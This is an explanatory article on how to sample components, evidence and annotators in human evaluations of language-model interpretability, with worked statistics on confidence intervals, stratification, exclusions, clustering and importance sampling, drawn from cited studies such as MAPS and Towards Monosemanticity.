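# Sampling and annotator agreement in human evaluation of model interpretability

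## What a human study of model components measures

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what the parts of a trained neural network do. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers without labelling any of them, so a researcher who claims that some part of a network maps countries to their capitals needs evidence. That evidence often comes from a human study, in which the researcher picks a sample of parts, shows people a record of what each part does, and asks for a judgement. The result is usually a percentage, such as the share of parts in which people found a pattern or the share of descriptions they thought accurate. What the percentage means depends on what people judged and on how the researcher chose the parts, the records and the people.

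### Heads, neurons and latents

A component is any part of a model that researchers try to interpret. Most studies examine attention heads, neurons or the latents of sparse autoencoders.

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a list of numbers for each token, called its hidden state. Each layer updates these hidden states. An attention head is a unit within a layer that moves information between tokens. For each token, one part of the head computes weights over the tokens it can draw on. Another part transforms those tokens' hidden states, and the head adds their weighted sum to the current token's hidden state.

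Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, introduced a method called MAPS that reads the writing half straight from the model's parameters, without running the model on any text. It computes a matrix

$$M = E\,W_{VO}\,U$$

where E holds the list of numbers that stands for each token in the vocabulary, W_VO is the head's own matrix, and U turns the result back into scores over the vocabulary. The row of M for "France" then gives, for every token, how strongly the head promotes that token when it attends to "France". If Paris ranks near the top of that row, Cairo near the top of the row for Egypt, and so on through the atlas, the head looks like one that maps countries to capitals.

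A neuron is a single unit that outputs one number, its activation, for each input. Paulo and Belrose explain in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) that neurons are hard to interpret because they usually fire in diverse and seemingly unrelated contexts. A sparse autoencoder is meant to avoid this problem. It is a second network, trained to rewrite a hidden state as a sum of a few directions, called latents, from a large dictionary. The autoencoders that Paulo and Belrose examined could use only 32 latents at a time, in the hope that each latent would come to stand for something specific. Some latents do seem to be specific. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) gives the example of one that is most active on the English phrase "living room" and inactive on French.

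### Why researchers ask people

Calling a component interpretable claims that a person can understand it, so it makes some sense to ask a person. Paulo and Belrose treat human evaluation as the gold standard and consider a language model evaluator valid only insofar as its judgements correlate strongly with those of humans.

A more practical reason is that researchers now use language models to write thousands of component descriptions, and some are wrong. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, one latent had an AUC of 0.989 on a dataset about Italy (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation), which implies that it fires on Italian concepts, but GPT-4o described it as "names of researchers and scientific authors".

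People can also be too easily satisfied. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) says that reading attention weights drew early enthusiasm because they form token-to-token maps that resemble human reading patterns. According to the paper, these maps are useful for generating hypotheses but show only correlations, so a causal claim needs an intervention such as switching off an attention head.

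In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) compare the latents of vision models with concepts that people had already annotated in images, then change one attribute of an image to see whether the matched latent responds. This avoids a new user study, but it can find only concepts included in the annotations.

### Four tasks

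The people who do the judging are annotators, and studies give them one of four tasks, or several at once.

An annotator may have to judge whether a component shows any pattern at all. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), two of the paper's authors decided whether a clear explanation existed for each of 30 randomly sampled latents per autoencoder. For each latent, they looked at the 20 text examples with the highest activation, a random selection of weaker examples and the latent's approximate direct effect on the model's output. The paper acknowledges that this relies heavily on subjective judgement. The raters did it "collectively", which suggests they gave one verdict per latent, with no independent second verdict for comparison.

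A study can instead give people a description and ask how good it is. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) describe the usual method for vision models, in which crowd workers rate how well a description matches the images that activate a neuron most strongly. They object that this method considers only the strongest activations. If a neuron responded only to black dogs, workers would rate the description "dog" highly, even though most dogs don't activate the neuron.

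Researchers devise the categories that annotators assign. Elhelo and Geva gave their annotators the categories semantic, language, general and unnatural, but in the main text of their paper they sort 107 heads into semantic (38%), algorithmic (36%) and linguistic (26%). No measurement of the network could show that one scheme is right and the other wrong.

In a prediction task, the annotator says what the component does on some input, and the researcher checks the answer against what it did. In Paulo and Belrose's version, the annotator sees five short passages. Four activate a given latent and have the activating tokens highlighted. The fifth, the intruder, does not activate it and has random tokens highlighted. The annotator has to pick the intruder, and random guessing would be right 20% of the time. Paulo and Belrose did the task themselves on 56 latents and averaged 65%. With passages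 from the top tenth of a latent's activations, they reached 78%. They scored above 80% on a third of the latents and below 30% on one in seven.

The recorded activations show that those 65% were correct, so a second annotator isn't needed to confirm them. The other three tasks have no such record, so an annotator's answer can only be compared with another person's. Agreement between annotators therefore matters much more in those tasks, because without it readers can't tell whether a finding is about the component or the annotator.

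Researchers can often convert a judgement into a prediction, or into something close to one. Oikarinen and colleagues ask raters only whether a concept appears in an image, then correlate the answers with the neuron's activations across many images, so raters never have to judge the neuron itself. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) uses a similar method for attention heads, with GPT-4 in place of people. GPT-4 was given only an explanation of a head and had to predict whether the head would be active on each of 10 test prompts. The paper then compares these predictions with the head's measured activity. People could do this task equally well. In a recent human version, *C$^{2}$R* (2026), three annotators each made 450 activation predictions for a sample of 30 latents.

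A person may predict a latent's activations well without knowing what the latent contributes to the model's output. For this reason, Paulo and Belrose describe scoring explanations by predicted activations as entirely correlational. In separate work, they tried running a model on predicted activations in place of the real ones, with mostly negative results.

### Items, reliability and the three samples

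An item is whatever receives one label from each annotator. In some studies, an item is one component with one description. In the intruder task, it is a set of five passages, and each latent had 10 to 20 such sets on average, so there can be far more items than components.

The sampling frame is the complete list of components from which the researcher draws the sample, so it determines which components the results describe. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* left out dead latents, meaning those that did not activate once in 100,000 inputs. Its percentages therefore cover only live latents and don't measure how many of the dictionary's entries are useful.

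James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement measures for language data, treats agreement as the extent to which several annotators apply the same labels to the same items. Agreement is evidence of reliability, the degree to which other annotators would produce the same labels. It cannot establish validity, the degree to which the labels measure what the researcher says they measure. James points out that annotators may agree closely because the guidelines are oversimplified or biased, and may disagree because the material is ambiguous.

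In the MAPS paper, for example, the parameters of one head in GPT-2 small suggest that it copies names, because for 88% of the test names, the name itself ranks at the top of its row in M. But when Elhelo and Geva ran the model on the phrase "This is a document about" followed by a name, the head copied the name only 23% of the time. With a prompt made up of examples of copying, the rate was 92%. Annotators who see only the matrix can agree on a reliable label for what the head is able to do, but whether that label is valid depends on whether the study claims more than that.

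Every human study of components draws three samples: the components, the evidence shown for each one, and the annotators. Papers tend to call only the first a sample. The evidence is nearly always a tiny selection from what the researcher could have shown, and the annotators stand in for everyone else who could have done the job. A study can choose one sample well and another badly. Studying a thousand attention heads does not help if the evidence for each is unrepresentative, and well-chosen evidence does not make up for five annotators who share a blind spot. James notes that homogeneous groups of experts may reach high agreement while amplifying their shared biases. Crowd workers bring other problems. Oikarinen and colleagues measured an error rate of about 13% on Amazon Mechanical Turk, even with clear concepts such as "lizard".

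### The MAPS study

The human study in the MAPS paper combines several of these tasks, and the paper includes the instructions given to annotators.

What it evaluates is an automatic pipeline. For each head, the pipeline looks for the tokens on which the head has most effect. It multiplies a token's embedding (its row in E) by the head's matrix and compares the length of the result with the length of the original:

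$$\sigma_t = \frac{\lVert e_t W_{VO} \rVert}{\lVert e_t \rVert}$$

The method keeps the 30 tokens with the highest ratio and lists, for each, the five tokens that score highest in its row of M. GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, then describes the pattern in the 30 lines or answers "Unclear". For one head in Pythia 6.9B, the lines map "weeks" to "months", "month" to "year" and "years" to "decades", and GPT-4o described time periods that extend into longer ones. Elhelo and Geva ran this on all 2,224 heads of Pythia 6.9B and GPT-2 xl, and GPT-4o reported a pattern for 62% of them.

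To find out whether the patterns were there, Elhelo and Geva recruited five graduate students fluent in English and randomly sampled 138 heads from Pythia 6.9B (13.5% of its heads) and 134 from GPT-2 xl (11.2%). For each head, the students saw the same 30 lines that GPT-4o had received, along with GPT-4o's description. Those lines contain 150 token pairs, out of some 2.5 billion in a matrix over a vocabulary of 50,000. The rule for selecting them matters a good deal, because Elhelo and Geva found almost no overlap between these salient mappings and the highest-scoring ones in M (an average of 0.01 in GPT-2 xl, where 1 means identical sets).

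The instructions told the students to look for patterns in the mappings and then to answer up to three questions:

1. Did GPT-4o correctly identify the presence or lack of a pattern? The four possible answers combine whether the student saw a pattern with whether GPT-4o described one.
2. If the student saw a pattern and GPT-4o described one, how precise is the description? It could be correct and accurate, correct but too general or too specific, partially correct, or poor.
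3. If the student saw a pattern, is it semantic, language-related, general or unnatural?

So the study asks for a pattern judgement, a rating and a category, and never for a prediction.

Elhelo and Geva tried to define what counts as a pattern. It had to be apparent in at least 20 of the 30 mappings, and either the function from input to output had to be clear, as when words map to their first letters, or the output strings had to be highly related to each other, as when everything maps to numbers. A pattern among the input strings alone did not count. The threshold of 20 gives two students a definite rule, but each still has to decide whether each mapping fits. An observable pattern also doesn't have to be comprehensible, since the "unnatural" category covers mappings with no recognisable function behind them.

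GPT-4o was right about whether a pattern existed in 80% of cases (plus or minus about five points, given the sample size). In 87% of the failures, it described a pattern that the student could not see. GPT-4o described a pattern for 95% of the heads where the student saw one, and the students labelled fewer than 2% of descriptions "poor". In the lower layers, the students found fewer patterns, more unnatural patterns and more inaccurate descriptions. Elhelo and Geva conclude that the pipeline's quality is reasonable and that GPT-4o reliably detects observable patterns.

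The second of those conclusions holds up, but the same percentages also imply that GPT-4o described a pattern in about 36% of the heads where the students saw none. If 20% of cases were failures and 13% of those were missed patterns, then missed patterns made up about 2.6% of all cases. They were also 5% of the heads with a visible pattern, so those heads were a little over half of the sample. The invented patterns, about 17% of all cases, must all fall in the rest of the sample, which gives the 36% rate. Because the published figures are rounded, the true rate could be anywhere from about 31% to 46%. The 2% of "poor" descriptions don't include these invented patterns, because the students graded a description only if they had seen a pattern themselves.

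All of these numbers rest on the assumption that the students' answers are correct. The appendix does not state how many students judged each head, either in its text or in the captions of the charts that break down the answers by question and layer, and it gives no agreement coefficient. If only one student judged each head, each student judged about 54 heads and the 80% is based on one opinion per head. If all five students judged every head, the study collected 1,360 answers to the first question. In that case, either the five answers for each head were combined by an unstated rule, or the 80% is a share of answers rather than heads. The paper's phrase, "80% of the cases", fits both. Without a second opinion on the same heads, it is impossible to tell how many of GPT-4o's apparent failures would still count as failures if five other students had judged them.

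## How to sample attention heads and other components

A percentage from a human study applies only to the components in the sampling frame, the list from which the sample is drawn, so researchers should decide what they want to claim before making the list. A claim that most heads in Pythia 6.9B have a readable function requires a list of all 1,024 heads (32 layers with 32 heads each). For a claim about heads in late layers, the list should include only those layers, and researchers should decide which layers count as late before seeing any labels so that they aren't tempted to choose the boundary that gives the best result.

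A study that makes a claim about a circuit (a set of components that together carry out one task) should sample from the list of that circuit's components. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a circuit in GPT-2 small that contains 26 of the model's 144 heads. The circuit lets the model work out that if John and Mary go to a store and John hands over some milk, Mary receives it. Some of its heads copy names, but it would be a mistake to use the circuit as a list of all the model's name-copying heads. Elhelo and Geva found 21 name-copying heads in GPT-2 small besides the circuit's three main ones, and the researchers who traced the circuit had labelled only six of those 21, calling them backups.

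None of these lists supports a claim about language models in general, because even a thousand heads from one model are a sample of only one model.

### Four designs

| Design | What the researcher does | What the result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Census | Labels every component on the frame | The share in this frame, with no sampling error |
| Simple random sample | Gives every component the same chance of selection | An estimate for the whole frame, with an interval |
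| Sample stratified by layer | Draws at random within each layer | An estimate for the whole frame, and for single layers if each contributes enough components |
| Purposive sample | Picks components that look important or score highly | Statements about the chosen components only |

In a small model, it is realistic to inspect every head instead of a sample. For *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, one author inspected all 144 heads of GPT-2 small by looking at the ten autoencoder latents most strongly tied to each head. All ten were closely related in 14 heads, while the other 130 (90%) seemed to have at least two different roles.

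That 90% has no sampling error, but it could still have labelling error. The abstract gives the share as "at least 90%", but according to the main text, the inspection may have missed some single-purpose heads. If it missed one, the correct count would be 129 of 144, or 89.6%.

With larger frames, people can usually label only a sample. For a simple random sample, the researcher numbers the components and lets a random number generator choose. Taking the first components on the list instead is sometimes harmless. *Sparse Autoencoders Work on Attention Layer Outputs*, a post from an earlier stage of the same project, covers the first 50 latents in a dictionary of 16,384 and describes them as randomly chosen. This is reasonable because training starts from random numbers, so a latent's position in the dictionary is normally arbitrary. The same shortcut would give a very poor sample of attention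 heads, because the first 50 heads of Pythia 6.9B are the whole first layer and 18 heads from the second.

*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) is an early example of sampling by layer. Geva and colleagues studied feed-forward layers, which sit alongside attention in a transformer and process each token's hidden state separately. Each feed-forward layer has keys, which are lists of numbers that the layer compares with the hidden state. The better the match, the larger the key's coefficient. Their model had 16 layers with 4,096 keys each, or 65,536 keys in total. They drew 10 keys at random from each layer, 160 in total, or about one in 410.

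For each key, one graduate student in language processing read the 25 pieces of training text with the highest coefficients. The student listed every pattern that occurred in at least three of them and marked each one as shallow (such as ending in the same word) or semantic (such as a shared topic). The students found at least one pattern for every key, and 3.6 on average. Shallow patterns dominated layers 1 to 9, and semantic patterns were more common in layers 10 to 16.

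Ten keys is a small sample for describing a layer, but Geva and colleagues also tested the layer trend on 1,600 keys, 100 per layer. They could test ten times as many because this test needed no annotators. They removed the first, the last or a random token from each key's top 50 texts and measured how much the coefficient changed. Removing the last token changed the coefficient less in the upper layers, as one would expect if keys there depend less on the final word.

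Purposive samples suit narrower questions. In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), crowd workers rated the interpretability of sparse autoencoder latents from 0 to 100. Latents drawn uniformly at random averaged 52.8. The 30 latents with the largest estimated effect on a subject–verb agreement task averaged 62.3, and the top 30 for a task based on Bias in Bios, a dataset of biographies, averaged 81.5. Treating the last figure as typical of all latents would overestimate their average by almost 29 points. It is still a valid figure for the latents that matter most in the biography task, and the paper lists all three groups side by side.

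Selecting components by score can also concentrate the sample in a few layers. Each key in a feed-forward layer comes with a value, a second list of numbers that the layer adds to its output in proportion to the key's coefficient. Geva and colleagues converted the values into predictions about the next token and took the 100 with the most confident top prediction. Of these, 97 came from layers 11 to 16. An average over the 100 would mostly reflect those six layers rather than the other ten.

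### How precise a random sample is

Suppose that a researcher draws n components at random from a frame of N and finds a pattern in a share p̂ of them. The usual 95% interval for the share in the whole frame is

$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}\cdot\frac{N-n}{N-1}}$$

The second fraction is the finite population correction. It accounts for the components that the researcher has already labeled, which need no estimating. When the sample is a tiny part of the frame, the correction is close to 1 and makes almost no difference. In a census, the correction is 0, so the interval has zero width.

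The MAPS sample from Pythia 6.9B included 138 of 1,024 heads. If annotators found a pattern in 80% of them, the first fraction would be 0.16/138, or 0.00116, and the correction would be 886/1,023, or 0.866. The square root of the product is 0.0317, and multiplying by 1.96 gives 0.062. The interval is therefore 80% plus or minus about 6 points. Without the correction, the margin would be 6.7 points, so for a sample of this size the correction is worth including but makes little difference.

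Researchers can also work backwards from the precision they want. For a margin of d, the calculation first finds the sample size for an unlimited frame and then shrinks it:

$$n_0=\frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{d^2},\qquad n=\frac{n_0}{1+\frac{n_0-1}{N}}$$

With p = 0.8 and d = 0.05, n₀ is 245.9 and n is 198.4, so a margin of plus or minus 5 points requires 199 heads. This is 61 more than the MAPS sample and narrows the margin by a little over one point. A margin of plus or minus 3 points would require 410 heads, or 40% of the model. A researcher who doesn't know what share to expect should assume 50%, the worst case, which requires 280 heads for a margin of 5 points.

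When the sampling frame is large, its size hardly affects precision. Geva and colleagues' sample of 160 keys would give practically the same precision whether the model had 65,536 keys or ten times as many.

The interval covers only the luck of the draw. It would be just as narrow if every label were wrong.

### What four heads can show about a layer

A sample of 138 heads spread over 32 layers has about four heads per layer. Papers often plot results by layer anyway, and readers compare the bars. The interval above is useless for comparing layers. If all four sampled heads in a layer have a pattern, p̂ is 1 and the square root is 0, so the formula gives 100% with a margin of error of zero.

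The Wilson interval behaves better with small samples and with shares near 0 or 1. It is

$$\frac{\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\;\pm\; z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. When every component in the sample has a pattern, the lower bound simplifies to n/(n + z²). For four out of four, that is 4/7.84, or 51%. So a layer with a perfect score might have a pattern in barely half of its heads. Three out of four gives an interval from 30% to 95%, and two out of four gives 15% to 85%. These intervals overlap so much that the plot can't put the three layers in order.

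The Wilson formula doesn't account for the layer having only 32 heads, but correcting for this doesn't strengthen the result. If 13 of the 32 heads had a pattern, four heads chosen at random would all have one only 2.0% of the time. With 14 heads, this would happen 2.8% of the time. An exact 95% interval excludes counts that would produce this result less than 2.5% of the time, so its lower bound is 14 heads, or 44%.

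Geva and colleagues' result shows how much pooling the layers helps. Ten keys out of ten in one layer give a Wilson lower bound of 72%. All 160 out of 160 give 98%, so the claim that nearly every key has some pattern is on firm ground as far as sampling goes. (Whether a pattern in three texts out of 25 is a high enough bar is another matter.)

Even a sample of 30 components per layer leaves a wide confidence interval. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* reports intervals for its samples of 30 latents using the Clopper–Pearson method, which is exact and usually produces slightly wider intervals than Wilson's. In GPT-2 small, 97% of the sampled latents in layer 4 were interpretable, with an interval from 82.8% to 99.9%. This clearly differs from layer 8, where 60% were interpretable, with an interval from 40.6% to 77.3%. In layer 7, 70% were interpretable, with an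 interval from 50.6% to 85.3%, so these samples are too small to show whether layer 7 is really better than layer 8.

A researcher interested in one layer of Pythia 6.9B should probably label all 32 of its heads. To study a trend across the model, it makes more sense to group the layers into a few bands chosen in advance. With three bands, a sample of 138 would have about 46 heads in each, and at 80% the margin for each band would be about 11 points.

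### Dividing the sample among layers

Proportional allocation samples the same fraction of components from each layer. Attention layers within a model normally have the same number of heads, so this means sampling an equal number from each.

The main benefit of stratifying by layer is that every layer is represented. A simple random sample of 138 heads from Pythia 6.9B has about a one in four chance of missing at least one layer, and on average nearly two layers contribute one head or none. Coverage matters because in the MAPS study, GPT-4o described a pattern in 60% to 96% of heads in the middle and upper layers but only 20% to 60% in the early and last ones.

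Stratifying also makes the overall estimate more precise, though usually not by much. Suppose 40% of the heads in 12 of the 32 layers have a pattern, and 80% of the heads in the other 20 layers do. A simple random sample of 128 heads would have a margin of error of 7.7 points, and sampling four heads from each layer would reduce it to 7.2.

Sometimes a researcher wants more heads from some layers than from others. Suppose the researcher is especially interested in the last eight layers (256 heads), and samples 80 heads there but only 60 from the other 24 layers (768 heads). Annotators find a pattern in 64 of the 80 late heads and 30 of the 60 others. The combined figure, 94 of 140 or 67%, is a wrong estimate for the whole model because more than half of the sample comes from a quarter of the heads.

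To correct this, the researcher weights each group's share by the group's part of the frame:

$$\hat p=\sum_h \frac{N_h}{N}\,\hat p_h = 0.25\times 0.80+0.75\times 0.50=0.575$$

Here N_h is the number of heads in group h and p̂_h is the share with a pattern in that group's sample. The estimate for the model is 57.5%, almost ten points below the raw figure. The margin needs the same weights:

$$1.96\sqrt{\sum_h\left(\frac{N_h}{N}\right)^2\frac{\hat p_h(1-\hat p_h)}{n_h}\cdot\frac{N_h-n_h}{N_h-1}}$$

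which comes to 9.3 points. Proportional allocation would have put 35 heads in the late layers and 105 in the rest, for a margin of 7.3 points. In return for the worse overall figure, the researcher gets a much better one for the late layers, where the margin falls from 12.3 points to 7.3. That's a good trade if the paper is about late layers and a bad one if it is about the model.

When comparing two methods, sampling equal numbers from each makes more sense than sampling proportionally. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) compares a new kind of autoencoder with a baseline. For Pythia-2.8B, each of five raters judged one randomly sampled latent from every autoencoder of both kinds, without knowing which autoencoder it came from. They judged 150 latents in total, which implies 30 autoencoders with five latents each. Because every rater judged equal numbers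 from both kinds, a strict rater lowered both scores without favouring either kind.

Five latents give almost no information about a single autoencoder, so the comparison depends on pooling 75 latents on each side. If about half were interpretable on each side, the margin of error for the difference would be around 16 percentage points, though using the same raters for both sides might narrow it. A study of this size can detect a large difference but could easily miss a modest one.

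### What exclusions do to the result

Researchers often remove components from the sampling frame before they sample, which can change the result more than sampling error does. For example, *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* excluded dead (inactive) latents from its percentages.

*Sparse Autoencoders Work on Attention Layer Outputs* has the simplest example of how the interpretable share depends on whether dead latents are counted. Of the first 50 latents, 38 (76%) were live, and 31 of those (82%) were interpretable. The headline figure is 82%, which excludes dead latents. The interpretable share of all 50 is 62%.

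The gap is wider in some layers of GPT-2 small. *Attention SAEs Scale to GPT-2 Small* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the share of dead latents for each of 12 autoencoders. These seem to be the same autoencoders as in the later paper, since the sparsity and reconstruction figures match in every layer. The last column below is the live share multiplied by the share of live latents that were interpretable, so it counts dead latents as uninterpretable.

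| Layer | Dead latents | Interpretable, of live latents | Interpretable, of all latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13% | 97% | 84% |
| 1 | 49% | 87% | 44% |
| 4 | 5% | 100% | 95% |
| 7 | 58% | 70% | 29% |
| 11 | 84% | 66% | 11% |

Averaged over all 12 layers, 81% of live latents were interpretable, compared with 54% of all latents. The choice of which latents to include therefore changes the result by 27 points, and the paper describes this choice in one sentence of its appendix.

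Someone who wants to understand the model can reasonably leave out dead latents, because a latent that never activates plays no part in what the autoencoder does. But dead latents probably matter when choosing between two autoencoders, since a dictionary in which five out of six entries are dead has wasted most of its capacity. The cutoff for calling a latent dead is also a choice, and a latent that responds only to a language missing from the 100,000 inputs used to check for activity would count as dead. The safest course is to give both percentages, with and without dead latents.

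Weighting matters less here. The paper's overall figure for GPT-2 small, 80%, is a plain average of the 12 layers, although the dictionaries for layers 5 and 7 were twice as large as the others and the share of live latents varied enormously. Weighting each layer by its number of live latents would raise the figure to about 82%, using the dead shares from *Attention SAEs Scale to GPT-2 Small*. The increase is partly luck, because layer 11, one of the least interpretable layers, also has by far the fewest live latents.

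Annotators can also exclude heads after sampling, by skipping those they find too confusing to judge. Suppose they skip 18 of 138 heads and find a pattern in 96 of the remaining 120, or 80%. The true share in the sample is between 70% (96 of 138), if none of the skipped heads has a pattern, and 83% (114 of 138), if all of them do. The lower figure is more plausible because people are more likely to give up on heads with no clear pattern, so dropping the skipped heads tends to make the model look more interpretable than it is. It is better to give annotators an "unable to judge" option and keep those heads in the denominator.

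### Several items from one component

The calculations so far assume one label per component. Many studies collect several, and it is easy to mistake the number of items for the sample size. Khan and colleagues, for example, had people score four explanations for each of 17 components, which makes 68 items. But some components are easier to explain than others, so the four scores for one component tend to go up or down together. A fourth score for the same component therefore adds less information than a first score for a new one.

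The design effect measures the loss. With m items per component, it is

$$1+(m-1)\rho$$

where ρ, the intraclass correlation, describes how similar items from the same component are. At 0, they are no more alike than items from different components. At 1, they always get the same label. Dividing the number of items by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent items that would give the same precision.

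If ρ is 0.5, the design effect for four items per component is 2.5, so 68 items provide about as much information as 27 independent ones. At a share of 80%, the margin of error would be 15 percentage points, compared with 9.5 for 68 independent items. The effective sample size would be about 43 if ρ were 0.2 and 17 if ρ were 1. With ρ at 1, the three extra explanations for each component would add nothing to the overall estimate.

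The remedy is to spread the items over more components. Two explanations for each of 34 components would also make 68 items, and with ρ at 0.5 they would be equivalent to about 45 independent items. Choosing how many people should label each item involves a similar trade-off.

Researchers don't need to guess ρ once they have the labels. They can calculate one share for each component, treat those 17 shares as the sample, and divide their standard deviation by the square root of 17 to get the standard error. For more complicated statistics, the cluster bootstrap estimates standard errors by resampling whole components with all of their items. Both methods account for similarity within components, but not between them. Khan and colleagues' 17 components came from only 10 circuits, so if components in the same circuit are alike, researchers should resample circuits instead.

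The loss grows quickly when each component supplies many items. Geva and colleagues also reported the share of texts in each layer that showed shallow or semantic patterns. The 250 texts in each layer came from only 10 keys. Even if ρ is 0.2, 25 texts per key give a design effect of 5.8, so the 250 texts are equivalent to about 43 independent texts. With ρ near 1, they would be equivalent to about 10.

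Sampling whole layers saves effort but reduces the effective sample size. Four complete layers of Pythia 6.9B contain 128 heads. If heads in the same layer are slightly alike (ρ = 0.15), the design effect for 32 heads per layer is 5.65, so the 128 heads provide about as much information as 23 independently sampled heads. Taking four heads from each of the 32 layers also gives 128 heads, but avoids this loss because it includes every layer.

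Clustering can be useful for comparing explanations. In Khan and colleagues' study, four language models explained the same 17 components, so no model scored higher simply because it got easier ones.

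## What evidence to show annotators about each component

Annotators see only a sample of each component's behaviour, and this sample needs as much care as the sample of components. Showing only the inputs with the strongest activations works well for giving annotators a first idea of what a component does, but it is a poor way to check that idea.

### What the strongest activations leave out

Suppose a researcher runs a latent on 10,000 short passages and GPT-4o describes the latent as "days of the week". The 20 passages with the strongest activations all mention a weekday, so annotators who see only those 20 will approve the description every time. The full record looks worse:

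| | Mentions a weekday | Doesn't mention one | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent active | 80 | 120 | 200 |
| Latent silent | 320 | 9,480 | 9,800 |
| Total | 400 | 9,600 | 10,000 |

The description fits only 40% of the passages that activate the latent. The other 120 have weaker activations and might be about train timetables or dental appointments. The latent also stays silent on 80% of the passages that do mention a weekday. The correlation between "active" and "mentions a weekday" is

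$$\frac{80\times 9480-120\times 320}{\sqrt{200\times 9800\times 400\times 9600}}=0.26$$

where 1 would mean that the description predicts the latent perfectly.

Showing annotators some weaker activations would reveal the 120 passages that don't fit, but not the 320 on which the latent doesn't activate, because any list of activating passages leaves those out. To find them, the researcher has to search for passages that mention weekdays, whether or not the latent activates on them.

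It also matters whether annotators see the same inputs that produced the description. In the MAPS study, the students judged GPT-4o's descriptions against the same lines GPT-4o had been given. This fairly tests whether GPT-4o described those lines accurately, but not whether the description fits anything else the head does. Inputs that weren't used to write the description would test that.

### Sampling across the activation range

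In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) set out to avoid relying on the strongest activations, which they considered a weakness of their earlier work. They had trained a sparse autoencoder on a small one-layer transformer and wanted to know whether the autoencoder's latents were easier to interpret than the layer's 512 neurons.

For each component, they divided the range between zero and the maximum activation into 11 equal intervals and sampled evenly from them. The annotator formed one interpretation of the component from all the intervals, together with the tokens that the component makes more likely as the next word. He then scored intervals separately against that interpretation. The rubric had a maximum of 14 points:

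- up to 3 for confidence in the interpretation
- up to 5 for how well the highlighted tokens fitted it
- up to 3 for how well the effects on the next token fitted it, plus a consolation point if the effects that didn't fit were clearly weaker
- up to 3 for how specific the interpretation was

The annotator, Adam Jermyn, was one of the paper's authors and scored 412 intervals from 162 latents and neurons blind. The median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, which means that he couldn't form a hypothesis for a typical neuron. Intervals with weaker activations fitted the interpretations less well.

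The same person scored both kinds of component, so an annotator's strictness or leniency can't explain a gap of 12 points. He may sometimes have guessed which kind he was looking at, though, since a neuron's examples tend to be a jumble. The score of 12 itself is less certain, because it is one person's opinion and only 5 of the 14 points depend directly on the tokens in the interval. If the other ratings describe the latent as a whole, as their wording suggests, an interval full of tokens that don't fit could still score 9. Bricken and colleagues considered anything above 8 quite interpretable, though they called that threshold very subjective. A study that scores intervals would do better to report the token rating separately.

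Researchers who sample evenly from the intervals must also decide how to weight the results, as they must when they sample some layers more heavily than others. Suppose that 80% of a latent's activations fall in the lowest of 11 intervals and 2% in each of the others, and that the description fits 30% of the examples in the lowest interval and all the examples elsewhere. The average fit is 94% if all intervals count equally, 44% if each interval is weighted by how often its activations occur, and about 83% if each activation is weighted by its strength.

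All three figures are correct, but they measure different things. The 44% is the share of the latent's activations that the description fits. The 83% may be more relevant to someone who cares about the latent's contribution to the layer's output, because weak activations contribute little. The 94% is hard to defend as a measure of anything but the sampling plan. In the automated part of their study, Bricken and colleagues weighted examples by how often they would occur. A human study can apply the same weighting afterwards if the researcher has recorded which interval each example came from.

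### Importance sampling, step by step

Covering the activation range still leaves out inputs that match the description but don't activate the component. *Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, CVPR 2026), a paper on neuron explanations, describes a way to cover both the range and these inputs cheaply enough for large studies.

They estimate the correlation between a neuron's activations and the presence of the described concept, over a whole dataset of N images:

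$$\rho=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bar a_i\,\bar c_i$$

Here ā_i is the neuron's activation on image i, minus its mean and divided by its standard deviation. c̄_i is the image's label, normalized the same way, where the label is 1 if the image contains the concept and 0 if it doesn't. The activations take very little compute, but people have to provide the labels, and labeling all 50,000 images would cost about $600 for a single neuron and description.

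Most concepts are too rare for annotators to label only a uniform random sample of images. If 50 of the 50,000 images show a lizard, a random sample of 180 has an 84% chance of including none of them. Every label is then 0, and the correlation can't be computed. If the sample does include a lizard, that image has a large effect on the estimate, because its standardised label is about 32, compared with −0.03 for an image without a lizard.

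Importance sampling deals with this by drawing informative images more often and then correcting for having done so. The correlation is an average of products, and the estimate varies least when each image's chance of selection is proportional to the size of its product, |ā_i c̄_i|. The researcher can't calculate that without knowing the labels. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore get rough labels from SigLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a piece of text, and draw images with probability

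$$q_i=0.8\,q_i^{\text{SigLIP}}+0.2\,\frac{1}{N}$$

where the first part is proportional to the size of the product with SigLIP's guess in place of the real label. The second part is plain uniform sampling.

Raters then mark which of the selected images contain the concept. Each image gets a weight, w_i = (1/N)/q_i, which is its chance of selection under uniform sampling divided by its actual chance. The researcher uses these weights to estimate the mean and standard deviation of the labels, standardises, and computes

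$$\hat\rho=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i\in S}w_i\,\bar a_i\,\bar c_i$$

over the n images in the sample S.

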